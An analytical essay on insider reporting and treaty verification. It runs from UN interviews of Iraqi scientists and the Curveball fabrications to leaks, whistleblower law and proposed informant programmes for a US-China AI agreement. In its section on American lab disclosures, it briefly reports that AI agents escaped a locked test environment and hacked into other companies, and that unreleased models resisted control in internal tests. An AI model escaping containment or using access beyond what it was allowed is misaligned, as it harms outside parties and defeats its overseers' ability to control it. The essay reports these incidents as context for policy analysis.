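In February 1996 Kamel and his brother returned to Iraq on a promise of pardon, and men of their own clan killed them within days. Every Iraqi official must have known about the killings. A cousin who had defected with them stayed in Jordan and later hid in Europe, according to Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003).

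### The right to a private interview

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. They returned in November 2002 under UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* gave them new powers and promised private access to any official or other person they wanted to question. They could choose how and where to hold an interview, exclude Iraqi observers, and take the witness and family members out of the country.

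These rights bound the Iraqi state, but they did not oblige any scientist to talk. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told diplomats that his agency had no authority to force anyone to give an interview. Blix likewise said he would not force anyone to go abroad or defect. Iraq could therefore formally comply with the clause even if every scientist declined to be interviewed.

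The inspectors first needed the names of people to question. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) criticizes Iraq's first list, delivered in December, for omitting people Iraq had named in earlier declarations. Iraq later supplied many more names, including those of over 300 people in the nuclear field, as ElBaradei told the Council in a February statement published by the IAEA.

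The inspectors then invited individuals to meet them without an official observer, or "minder". A press statement from the IAEA (2003) describes one typical day, 25 January 2003. Two people refused to meet UNMOVIC without a witness. An IAEA team flew to a plant in the north to interview a third person, who also refused to speak alone, so the team questioned him in front of an official. Three days later, the IAEA (2003) reported that UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and obtained none.

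At talks in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. The first three people accepted on 6 and 7 February, just before Blix and ElBaradei returned for more talks. UN News' *UN officials conduct 3 more private interviews* reports that UNMOVIC questioned a senior scientist for about four hours and a missile expert for two and a half. Blix called the three interviews informative in a speech quoted in PBS's *The Findings of the U.N. Security Council*.

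Then the refusals resumed in a new form. People agreed to come without a minder but insisted on taping the conversation. UNMOVIC rejected this condition. The IAEA accepted it for a time, and the interviewees kept the recordings.

Blix (2003) reported in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews by 7 March and that 10 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* gives final totals of 54 requests and 14 interviews.

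| Date in 2003 | Private interviews UNMOVIC had requested | Private interviews held | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| 18 March (withdrawal) | 54 | 14 | 26% |

The timing suggests that the government decided how many scientists would accept interviews. Scientists changed their minds on the eve of high-level talks, and again in the week before Blix addressed the Council, while American forces were gathering in the Gulf. In the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei said international pressure might explain the improvement. If so, the acceptance rate reflects Saddam's calculations more than individual scientists' willingness to talk.

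No interview took place abroad. American officials had argued all along that scientists would speak freely only outside Iraq, and on 7 March Blix and ElBaradei said they would soon request such interviews. Eleven days later the UN withdrew its inspectors because war was about to begin. UNMOVIC had only recently received the names of the people who had destroyed Iraq's anthrax, and it never reached them. Their testimony might have settled one of the largest open questions.

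### Why scientists refused, and what a refusal is worth

On the morning of the failed interviews of 25 January, a young man stopped a convoy of inspectors in Baghdad and jumped into the lead vehicle, shouting "save me". UN staff handed him over to the Iraqi authorities. Twelve days later, Amnesty International's *Fear for safety/"disappearance"/fear of torture or ill-treatment* (2003) identified him as Adnan Abdul Karim Enad, aged 28, and said that nobody had seen him since. Amnesty had heard that he was trying to deliver documents, but UN officials said that his notebook was empty, according to the Southeast Missourian's *More Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews*. He may have known nothing about weapons, but television stations around the world had shown the scene, and scientists considering a UN interview could see how little protection the UN offered.

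President George W. Bush accused Saddam of threatening to kill scientists who agreed to private interviews. Blix was more guarded, but he too thought a long run of refusals would be hard to explain except by intimidation. The offer to take families abroad addressed part of the problem, but it could hardly have covered every parent, cousin and colleague whom the security services might punish. Having a minder or a tape recorder present could also protect a scientist, because he could then prove that he had revealed nothing he shouldn't have.

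After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no revived nuclear programme and no stocks of biological weapons. Iraq had missiles that flew farther than allowed, but it had declared them. About three-quarters of the requests for private interviews had failed even though Iraq had very little left to hide.

That limits what a refusal can prove. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is hiding weapons. Even if every scientist in a guilty country would refuse, and only 74% would in an innocent one, a single refusal raises that chance to just 57%. Forty refusals would be strong evidence if forty people had decided independently, but these people all feared the same security service and may have had the same instructions. People in Iraq kept silent even though the arsenal no longer existed, as Pigden's idea of defectibility would suggest.

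Testimony that Iraq had no banned weapons was also weak evidence. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003), Blix warned that the regime "continued to cast a shadow on the credibility of all interviews". A scientist who denied that Iraq had such weapons was saying what Saddam wanted, whether or not it was true. Al-Saadi, the adviser who had blamed Kamel in 1998, made this denial before the war. AP's *Saddam Hussein's Science Adviser Surrenders* reports that he repeated it when he surrendered to American forces in April 2003. The denial was true, and Saddam could no longer punish him by then, but his record gave people little reason to believe him.

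Secrecy inside the government made the problem worse. According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy the stocks. Such secrecy can therefore hide compliance as well as cheating. The WMD Commission doubted that even a spy among those advisers would have settled whether Iraq was complying.

Interviews did help when inspectors could check the answers against other evidence. Most American agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but Iraq said they were for rockets. The IAEA questioned the engineers and compared their answers with design drawings, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. It found that Iraq had taken the tubes' tolerances from a few imported rockets before 1987 and later changed them after production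 problems. The IAEA correctly concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. It had kept holding interviews under conditions it disliked because an answer given in front of a minder could still conflict with a document.

### Curveball

While scientists in Baghdad were refusing to talk, American intelligence was relying on an Iraqi exile code-named Curveball, a chemical engineer whom German intelligence had questioned. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. He described mobile factories that made germ weapons, and claimed to have been present at a production accident that killed 12 people in 1998.

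Curveball's story of a move to trucks was plausible because inspectors had closed in on Iraq's fixed plants by 1995, and his technical descriptions were detailed enough for American contractors to confirm that the design would work. But the WMD Commission's report shows that nobody had done much to check the man himself. The German service would not let Americans question him and had said that he spoke no English. An American who did meet him, in May 2000, found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. The Pentagon unit that passed on his reports thought the analysts who read them were responsible for vetting him.

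Satellite images did count against him, because they showed a wall across the path that he said the trucks used at one site. Analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. A memorandum for a senior policymaker treated UNSCOM's years of fruitless searches as a sign that the mobile units were well hidden, which is reasoning that would prevent any inspection from clearing a suspect.

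Other witnesses seemed to support Curveball, but each had supplied a single report. One took back his story in October 2003. By May 2002, American officials had judged another, who came through an Iraqi exile group, to be a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, so analysts used it again that autumn. In December 2002, a senior CIA officer who distrusted Curveball argued that the supposed confirmation showed only that he had been to the places he described, not that anyone had made weapons there. She lost the argument to the agency's weapons analyst.

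In October 2002 American agencies declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and on 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim about mobile factories to the Security Council. UNMOVIC had been looking for them, and in March Blix reported that its inspectors had found mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no sign of banned work. After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, and travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

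Curveball had something to gain by talking. The same CIA officer noted that Curveball was more forthcoming while he needed help with resettlement, and became less helpful once he had it. Exiles are far enough from the regime to escape the fear that silences people at home, but their lies are harder to catch because investigators cannot visit their workplaces or question their colleagues.

Forged papers raised the same difficulty. At the 1995 debriefing, Kamel and the IAEA's representative agreed that a letter supposedly written to Kamel, which the agency had received by fax, was a fake. In 2003 the IAEA compared documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and established that the documents were not authentic. One referred to a meeting on Wednesday 7 July 2000, which was a Friday. The American embassy in Rome had received the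 documents the previous October, but the CIA had still not checked them when Bush cited Iraq's search for African uranium in his State of the Union address.

A report from an exile therefore needs physical or documentary support for the forbidden activity itself, and the check must be able to prove the report wrong. The imported growth medium met that standard in 1995, as did the aerial photographs of the launcher sites. Curveball described sites accurately, and under an AI agreement an exile could likewise describe a data centre correctly but lie about what its chips are running.

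The Curveball affair also complicates the claim that insider-based verification exposes only the open state. A closed state that has complied may be unable to prove it, because nobody trusts its scientists' denials and its rival may believe an exile instead. Blix insisted that missing records did not prove that weapons existed, but according to the IAEA, he had himself thought that Iraq probably still had some. Iraq's long history of deception made that a reasonable guess, and Saddam's reputation helped bring about the invasion. A false accusation against a nuclear-armed state would be more likely to wreck the agreement than to lead to an invasion.

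### Compulsion and the veto

Iraq had lost a war, lived under sanctions and faced a second invasion. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months, all without notice, and American U-2 aircraft photographed the country on its behalf. Even with that much leverage, UNMOVIC obtained only 14 private interviews.

Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to allow interviews, passed with the votes of all fifteen Security Council members, including China (Acronym Institute, *UNSC Resolution on Iraq*, 2002). The Council could not impose interviews on China or the United States in this way, because both are among its five permanent members, any of which can veto a resolution. An AI agreement between them would have to obtain interview rights by consent, as the interview rules proposed for AI assume, and either state could withdraw that consent.

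Resolution 1441 was also one-sided, since Iraq had no right to question American scientists. An AI agreement would presumably give both sides the same rights. A Chinese inspector could then invite an American engineer to a private meeting, and she would risk little by accepting unless her work was classified. A Chinese engineer invited by an American inspector might be afraid to meet without a witness.

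## What insiders reveal about American and Chinese AI laboratories today

The Soviet and Iraqi insiders worked in state weapons programmes. Most frontier AI work now takes place in companies, whose staff change employers, write open letters and post documents online. Their disclosures between 2024 and 2026 are a more direct test of the claim that American insiders talk and Chinese insiders do not. No AI agreement yet binds either country, so these disclosures can show how easily information gets out, but not whether insiders would reveal a breach.

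### What American staff disclose

On 28 July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter asking Washington to help develop the means to slow AI development. Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The number of signatures is weak evidence about the reporting rate, because the letter revealed no secrets and Anthropic's employees weren't defying their employer by signing what their chief executive had also signed. Fortune (2026) calls the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Earlier in the year, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees had taken more of a risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes their appeal to resist military pressure for looser limits on AI, at a time when both companies were reportedly negotiating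 with the Pentagon.

Some of the most useful disclosures came from the companies themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release. If an agreement had banned Model 2, Anthropic would presumably not have mentioned it. Voluntary disclosures like these make American laboratories look very transparent, but companies would stop making them in the cases that matter to a Verifier.

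Unauthorised leaks are better evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources inside and outside the two companies. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to train new models at all. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

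If 10,000 people knew of these debates and 25 of them spoke to Mills, the rate was 0.25%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 300 insiders would talk is about 53%. The 10,000 is a guess, and talking about a widely shared worry is safer than revealing a crime. Still, the result falls well inside the 7% to 95% range that seemed plausible for an open state.

The story would not have proved a treaty violation, because it gives no figure for the computing used for any model and no date or location for a training run. But a Chinese analyst who read it would know which companies to ask about and roughly what to ask. Under the strict draft by Scher and colleagues, that would justify demanding an inspection, and the inspectors would have to establish whether a violation had occurred.

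Other insiders have resigned in public. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in a single week in February. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's posts were warnings that gave a Verifier little to check, but they had an effect. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amodei then called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and leading executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September. The escapes from test environments must also have contributed. Binding rules made less progress because Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

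Outsiders may soon see more of the companies' unreleased work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal use. These evaluators might find a forbidden model that a company had kept out of its public reports. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

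### What American law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American whistleblower statute written for AI. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer may not punish or contractually silence employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The law protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press found that early drafts also covered contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, but that the final amendment removed them.

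Other employees have some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee of a developer may report violations of law, including SB 53, to the authorities. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages.

None of this fits a treaty violation well. A forbidden training run might endanger nobody in the near term, and it would break American law only if the agreement's limits had become domestic law. SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company could train a model with fifty times the computation allowed in the draft by Scher and colleagues without coming under the statute.

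The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone had broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the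 House and Senate*, 2026), but the full Senate had not, so the amendment was not yet law.

Secrecy contracts can deter people from speaking out even where the law might side with them. In 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company or lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that the underlying law did not change, so another company could propose similar terms. The federal bill would make such waivers of whistleblower rights unenforceable.

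All these protected channels end at the employer or an American public office. They help the American government learn what its companies are doing, but China learns of it only if the matter then becomes public. If the American government had itself ordered or tolerated the violation, an engineer who used these channels would be reporting it to those responsible. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her if she went to a newspaper instead. Giving a model's design directly to Chinese officials would be far more dangerous, because the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to 15 years in prison for passing on trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

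American openness toward a rival therefore depends much less on whistleblower law than on a free press and on people who accept some risk to their careers. No special statute protected Mills's sources, for example.

### If frontier work became classified

Almost everything disclosed so far concerns commercial work. If the government moved frontier training into classified programmes, staff would be bound by the Espionage Act of 1917 as well as their employment contracts. The act makes it a crime to give national defence information to people not entitled to it, with up to ten years in prison on each count, and courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. SB 53 would offer little help, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity and the statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

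A cleared engineer could still approach an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect defence contractors' staff from reprisals ordered by federal officials (Congress.wiki, 2026). Reforms like this make it safer to complain through official channels, but Beijing would learn nothing from those complaints.

People with security clearances sometimes go to the press, but often only after years. Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM programme in 2013, about six years after it began, and he had left the country before the story appeared. Clear Vision stayed secret for about four years. A forbidden training run would be finished in less time than either programme stayed secret.

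Classification would reduce both the number of people who know about a violation and the chance that each of them reports it. If it cut the number from 300 to 100 and the annual chance from 1% to 0.1%, the chance that an American violation would surface within a year would drop from 95% to about 10%. If a Chinese violation still had a 3% chance of surfacing, the detection gap would shrink from 92 percentage points to 7. This would greatly weaken the critics' complaint that insiders expose only the United States, but it would also remove China's main reason to believe that the United States was complying.

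There are modest signs of movement in this direction. OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), but running a finished model on such a network does not make its training secret. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies test ways of protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a government facility. Moving the research itself would be much harder, because the companies would have to obtain clearances for thousands of people, many of them foreign nationals, or do without those people.

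A partial move seems more likely, in which information would keep leaking from the commercial laboratories while a small team with security clearances did whatever the agreement prohibited. Chinese officials would then be making a serious mistake if they took the steady flow of stories from San Francisco as proof that the United States was complying.

### What has come out of China

Insider accounts also emerge from China's laboratories, though less often. In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI published an analysis of Huawei's newly released model, Pangu Pro MoE. It reported that the model's parameters correlated at 0.927 with those of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, whereas comparisons of similar models usually stay below 0.7. A self-described Huawei employee then posted a long account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to the summary in AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE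 AI #16*, the poster alleged that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly passed off rivals' models as its own, first Qwen and then DeepSeek-V3, and had trained on dirty data to remove Qwen's watermark. The poster also alleged that another team had meanwhile struggled to train models from scratch on Huawei's own chips. Huawei acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice, but denied having built on another company's model.

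The author gave no name, and there is no public record of what happened to them. The account would have been of limited use to a treaty Verifier, because it accused Huawei of doing less training than it claimed. Its description of work on domestic chips was more relevant, but Huawei had already published that. The company's paper on Pangu Ultra (2025) reports training the 135-billion-parameter model on 13.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly ten times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. The best evidence of what would have been a violation came from the company's own publicity, as it might have in California.

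The Pangu affair suggests that a technical check can prompt an insider to come forward. HonestAGI's outside analysis raised the suspicion, and a person who claimed inside knowledge then explained how the similarity had come about. Each account made the other more credible, even though HonestAGI's method was open to dispute and nobody could confirm that person's identity.

A leak from the hacking contractor i-Soon was more damaging to the state. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of the Shanghai company's documents on GitHub, including contracts, product manuals and staff chats. They showed that i-Soon hacked foreign governments and monitored dissidents for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The chats were full of complaints about low pay, so many observers suspected a disgruntled employee. Chinese police opened an investigation, but it is not publicly known whether they found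 the leaker. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight of the company's staff and two police officers over hacking that it said ran from about 2016 to 2023.

If a treaty had banned such hacking, these documents would have been close to ideal evidence, because they named customers, targets and prices. A similar leak from a data-centre contractor could expose a forbidden AI project. But the hacking had been going on for about eight years before the leak, which came from a private firm with unhappy staff. Getting information out of a military institute would probably have been harder, as it was in the Soviet Union.

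The closest Chinese parallel to Mills's story appeared in December 2025, when Reuters reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine for printing the most advanced chips. Western export controls are meant to keep this technology from China. Reuters's unnamed sources said that some staff worked under false names. The prototype was finished earlier in 2025 and stayed secret for less than a year. If an agreement had limited the production of advanced chips, the story would have been serious evidence against China. The project had recruited former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes such machines, and their foreign ties may have made the secret harder to keep.

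These leaks came from anonymous sources. No Chinese researcher has done anything like what Coxon or Kokotajlo did, because doing so would be dangerous. Under China's criminal law, giving state secrets to foreigners can bring life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death. A 2023 revision extended the Counter-Espionage Law to any documents or data that bear on national security, so an engineer cannot know in advance whether a training log counts. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, describes less formal pressures. Authorities deleted the posts of Lao Dongyan, a law professor who criticised state surveillance, and suspended her social media account. They barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. They have also imprisoned human rights lawyers and suppressed the independent organisations that a whistleblower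 might have turned to.

Wang notes that Chinese people can complain online about job losses and scams within limits set by the state. The Pangu author accused colleagues of cheating but also expressed hope that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's. A patriotic engineer with a grievance may therefore expose a company that is deceiving Beijing. The same engineer is less likely to expose a project that Beijing has ordered, and a secret breach of an AI agreement would probably be such a project.

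### Espionage as a substitute

People who are afraid to speak publicly may still talk to a foreign intelligence service, as Pasechnik did in 1989. The CIA has recruited sources in China, but the New York Times reported in 2017 that the Chinese authorities killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of them between late 2010 and the end of 2012. They shot one in front of colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor or a flaw in the agency's covert communications was to blame. A former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give China national defence information, but the court case did not establish that he had caused the deaths.

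The losses will have deterred others. They also show that, before 2010, about twenty people in China had been passing secrets to the CIA without the public in either country knowing. A count of published leaks misses such sources, so it understates how much the United States can learn about a closed state.

The CIA has recruited openly since October 2024, when it published instructions in Mandarin on how to contact it securely. In May 2025 it released two videos aimed at Chinese officials who feared being purged. The number of people who replied is secret. IFP still recommends that American intelligence agencies improve their collection on foreign AI development, which suggests that they don't already have good sources in Chinese laboratories.

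China has easier targets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than a thousand confidential files on the company's AI chips and software while secretly working with Chinese companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. American officials also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. An October 2026 bill targets such campaigns (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Hashim and colleagues recount that, at hearings in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips diverted to China through a customer whose owner they suspected might be a Chinese asset. He said he had been unaware of the possible diversion or the owner's possible ties to China.

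Most of this intelligence collection is aimed at acquiring technology. Distillation, for instance, copies what a model can do but provides almost no evidence of how much computing went into it or whether anyone broke a rule. But a spy inside a laboratory who can copy chip designs can also report a secret training run, without needing a whistleblower law or a newspaper.

If China is better at espionage, whether that widens the detection gap depends on how secret the American work is. As an illustration, suppose that China has a 50% chance of having a source who would reveal an American violation within a year, that the United States has only a 10% chance of having one who would reveal a Chinese violation, and that these chances are independent of whether anyone leaks openly.

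| American work and source of reports | American violation found | Chinese violation found | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial, leaks only | 95% | 3% | 92 points |
| Commercial, leaks and spies | 98% | 13% | 85 points |
| Classified, leaks only | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Classified, leaks and spies | 55% | 13% | 42 points |

When the work is commercial, Chinese spies add little, because an American violation would probably have surfaced anyway. American spies add more because there is so little open reporting on Chinese work. The gap therefore narrows slightly, even though China is five times as likely to have a source. When the work is classified, the better spy service has a real advantage and the gap widens. Clearances and background checks would make Chinese recruitment harder, so a 50% chance that China has a source may be too high for a classified project. At 20%, the gap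 would be about 15 points.

The two countries therefore differ greatly, but only in degree. Chinese insiders have revealed contracts, internal quarrels and at least one closely guarded state project. American insiders disclose such things far more often, sometimes under their own names, and usually lose no more than a job or money. The difference is largest for commercial laboratories and much smaller for classified work.

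Even a good CIA source in Beijing would not fully make up for China's lack of an independent press. The CIA could not publish the source's claims without risking the source's execution, and outsiders would have trouble judging whether the source was honest, as they did with Curveball. Chinese diplomats, by contrast, might only have to quote an American newspaper to accuse Washington of cheating.

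## Whistleblower programmes proposed for AI agreements

Several proposals for AI agreements would have each state promise to let its own employees report violations to the other side, whereas intelligence agencies recruit insiders without their government's consent. If such a promise worked in China, it would raise the reporting rate where it is lowest. Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed design, and ask how an employee could pass on a secret while her own government is watching her.

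### Visits to a secured building

Tools such as Tor hide who is communicating with whom, but Baker and colleagues point out that they do not protect an employee if a camera is pointing at her or someone has tampered with her computer. They propose that the Verifier physically secure a building near the laboratory. The agreement would oblige the Prover to send relevant employees there for brief visits at regular intervals, so that nobody attracts suspicion by going. All visits would last the same amount of time, because an employee who stayed much longer than her colleagues would give herself away.

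These rules hide the informant's identity, but the Verifier could reveal it by acting on the tip. If only five people knew where a hidden cluster of chips was, and inspectors then asked to see that site, the security services would have five suspects. The Verifier might have to wait for a second source, such as a satellite image, that could explain the request. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add that the Prover's spies might learn an informant's name from the Verifier, however careful its staff were.

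Some companies also have too many employees for everyone to go on these visits. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. Baker and colleagues would therefore limit visits mainly to the most relevant people, and suggest that anonymous online channels may be safe enough for employees whom nobody watches closely.

### Who chooses the visitors

Under this design, the Prover sends the employees, and a cheating state would prefer to leave out those who know about the violation. The Verifier could check the group against published papers and social media, check whether its size is normal for the work, and test whether each person knows what someone in that job should know. Baker and colleagues add that if the state sent impostors or an incomplete group, anyone in the group could report the deception.

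These checks would work fairly well at a company such as DeepSeek, which names the contributors to its models. They would do little to find a classified team whose members publish nothing, and a state that sent impostors would choose loyal ones. The underlying difficulty, as Harack and colleagues describe it, is that a state can credibly explain what a known team does but can hardly prove that no other team exists.

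The choice of visitors could matter as much as anything that happens during the visits. Suppose again that 300 people in a closed state know of a violation and that each has a 0.01% chance per year of reporting it. Suppose also that visiting raises a person's chance to 1%, the illustrative rate for an open state. If all 300 visit, the chance that at least one reports within the year is 95%. If the state lets only 30 visit, it is 28%, and if the state lets none visit, it stays at 3%.

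Baker and colleagues set out who would know about each kind of violation:

| Violation | People who would know |
|---|---|
| False declaration about known AI work | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials who ordered or coordinated the deception; specialists who fool the monitoring devices |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers on the hidden project, or on a lawful one altered to conceal it; the same officials and specialists; staff who manage or oversee the computers |
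| Undeclared data centre | All the groups above, plus builders, guards and maintenance workers; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; finance, procurement and legal staff |

A hidden data centre would involve the most people, but satellites and purchase records might also expose it. A false declaration would involve far fewer people, as would a small research project, which perhaps only insiders could reveal. Whistleblower programmes would therefore probably produce the most reports about the violations that the Verifier is best able to detect without them.

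Hardware security researchers may be easier to cover than other groups. A state that wanted to defeat monitoring equipment would probably need them, and there are not many. An academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the American total at 100 to 200, including graduate students, and another thought there were at least 200 serious ones in Europe. The Verifier might identify most of the leading specialists and give each a chance to talk. No figure was given for China, where a military institute could also train its own.

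### Reading a declaration without giving it away

An employee may hold evidence of a violation without realising it. If her team used 5,000 chips in March and her government declared 2,000, she would notice the discrepancy only if she saw the declaration. But declarations contain secrets that the Prover does not want the Verifier to read.

Baker and colleagues propose a supervised personal computer. The Prover loads it with information such as training code and how computing power is divided between projects. The employee reads the parts that concern her own work while a representative of each side watches from a position where neither can see her screen or keyboard. The Verifier may copy only a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string calculated from their contents that would change if anyone altered them. The Verifier can then compare hashes to confirm, without reading the files,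 that she read the same declaration the Prover had made elsewhere.

The two governments would also agree in advance on what an employee may disclose. She could describe a violation in general terms, with enough detail for inspectors to investigate, but could not hand over models, data or code. The governments would also agree on the Verifier's questions, so that the Prover could find out from its employees if the Verifier was pressing them for trade secrets. This safeguard could be dangerous in a closed state, because the Prover can learn about improper questions only by asking employees what the Verifier asked, and its security officers could also demand to know how they answered.

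Harack and colleagues consider an even narrower channel. Each visitor to a neutral facility would answer a single yes-or-no question, and the facility would add up many answers before telling both states the result. This would leak almost no information, but the result would be hard to act on. If 1,000 people visit in a year and each has a 0.1% chance of giving a mistaken or malicious yes, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. One or two yes answers would prove little, and nobody could ask the people who gave them which site they meant. The Prover would also learn that somebody had probably reported a violation.

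### Rewards, asylum and families

To encourage reports, Baker and colleagues suggest offering money and asylum, training staff, and favouring conscientious people in hiring. They model the rewards on those of the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines their tips help produce and awarded about $600 million in 2023. They would pay only for allegations that someone else can confirm, which would discourage fabrications like Curveball's. But a treaty violation may produce no fine to share, and a reward is worth little to someone who cannot leave a closed state. A Chinese engineer who suddenly became rich, for example, would have to explain why.

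The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes protection and asylum for whistleblowers. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials who give credible information in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates put at risk. Governments could not dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison them, or restrict their movements. Secrecy contracts could not stop them from reporting, and mistreating them would violate the agreement. States would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, issue travel documents and arrange safe transit. Scher and colleagues want these clauses because neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its accompanying inspection rules protect informants from their own governments.

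Two American laws have been cited as precedents for asylum. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union. Neither law depended on Moscow's cooperation, but the draft would require the accused state to let the witness and her family leave.

A whistleblower who fled abroad could not take everyone who mattered to her. Her home state could, for example, wait a year and then charge her brother with tax fraud. The draft agreement's Executive Council would decide whether that was retaliation, and China would be one of its first two members. Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of permanent sanctuary in a neutral third country, which might look less like joining the enemy but would not protect relatives who stayed behind. They think it is probably impossible to verify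 that a state is making no private threats.

The draft's own rules could also expose informants. Its technical body must protect their identities, but it must also give the United States and China all the information it receives about compliance, without filtering. Even if the body removed a Chinese engineer's name from her report, Beijing might identify her from the details. She might be safer reporting directly to an American official, which the draft would also protect.

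### Why Beijing might call it subversion

A Chinese official who told the CIA about a secret training run, in good faith and with credible evidence, would apparently count as a protected whistleblower under the draft. China would have to legalise an act it can now punish with death. Under the design by Baker and colleagues, it would also have to send its best engineers to private meetings with foreign officials, who might be able to offer them money and asylum. These meetings would give intelligence services an excellent opportunity to recruit spies.

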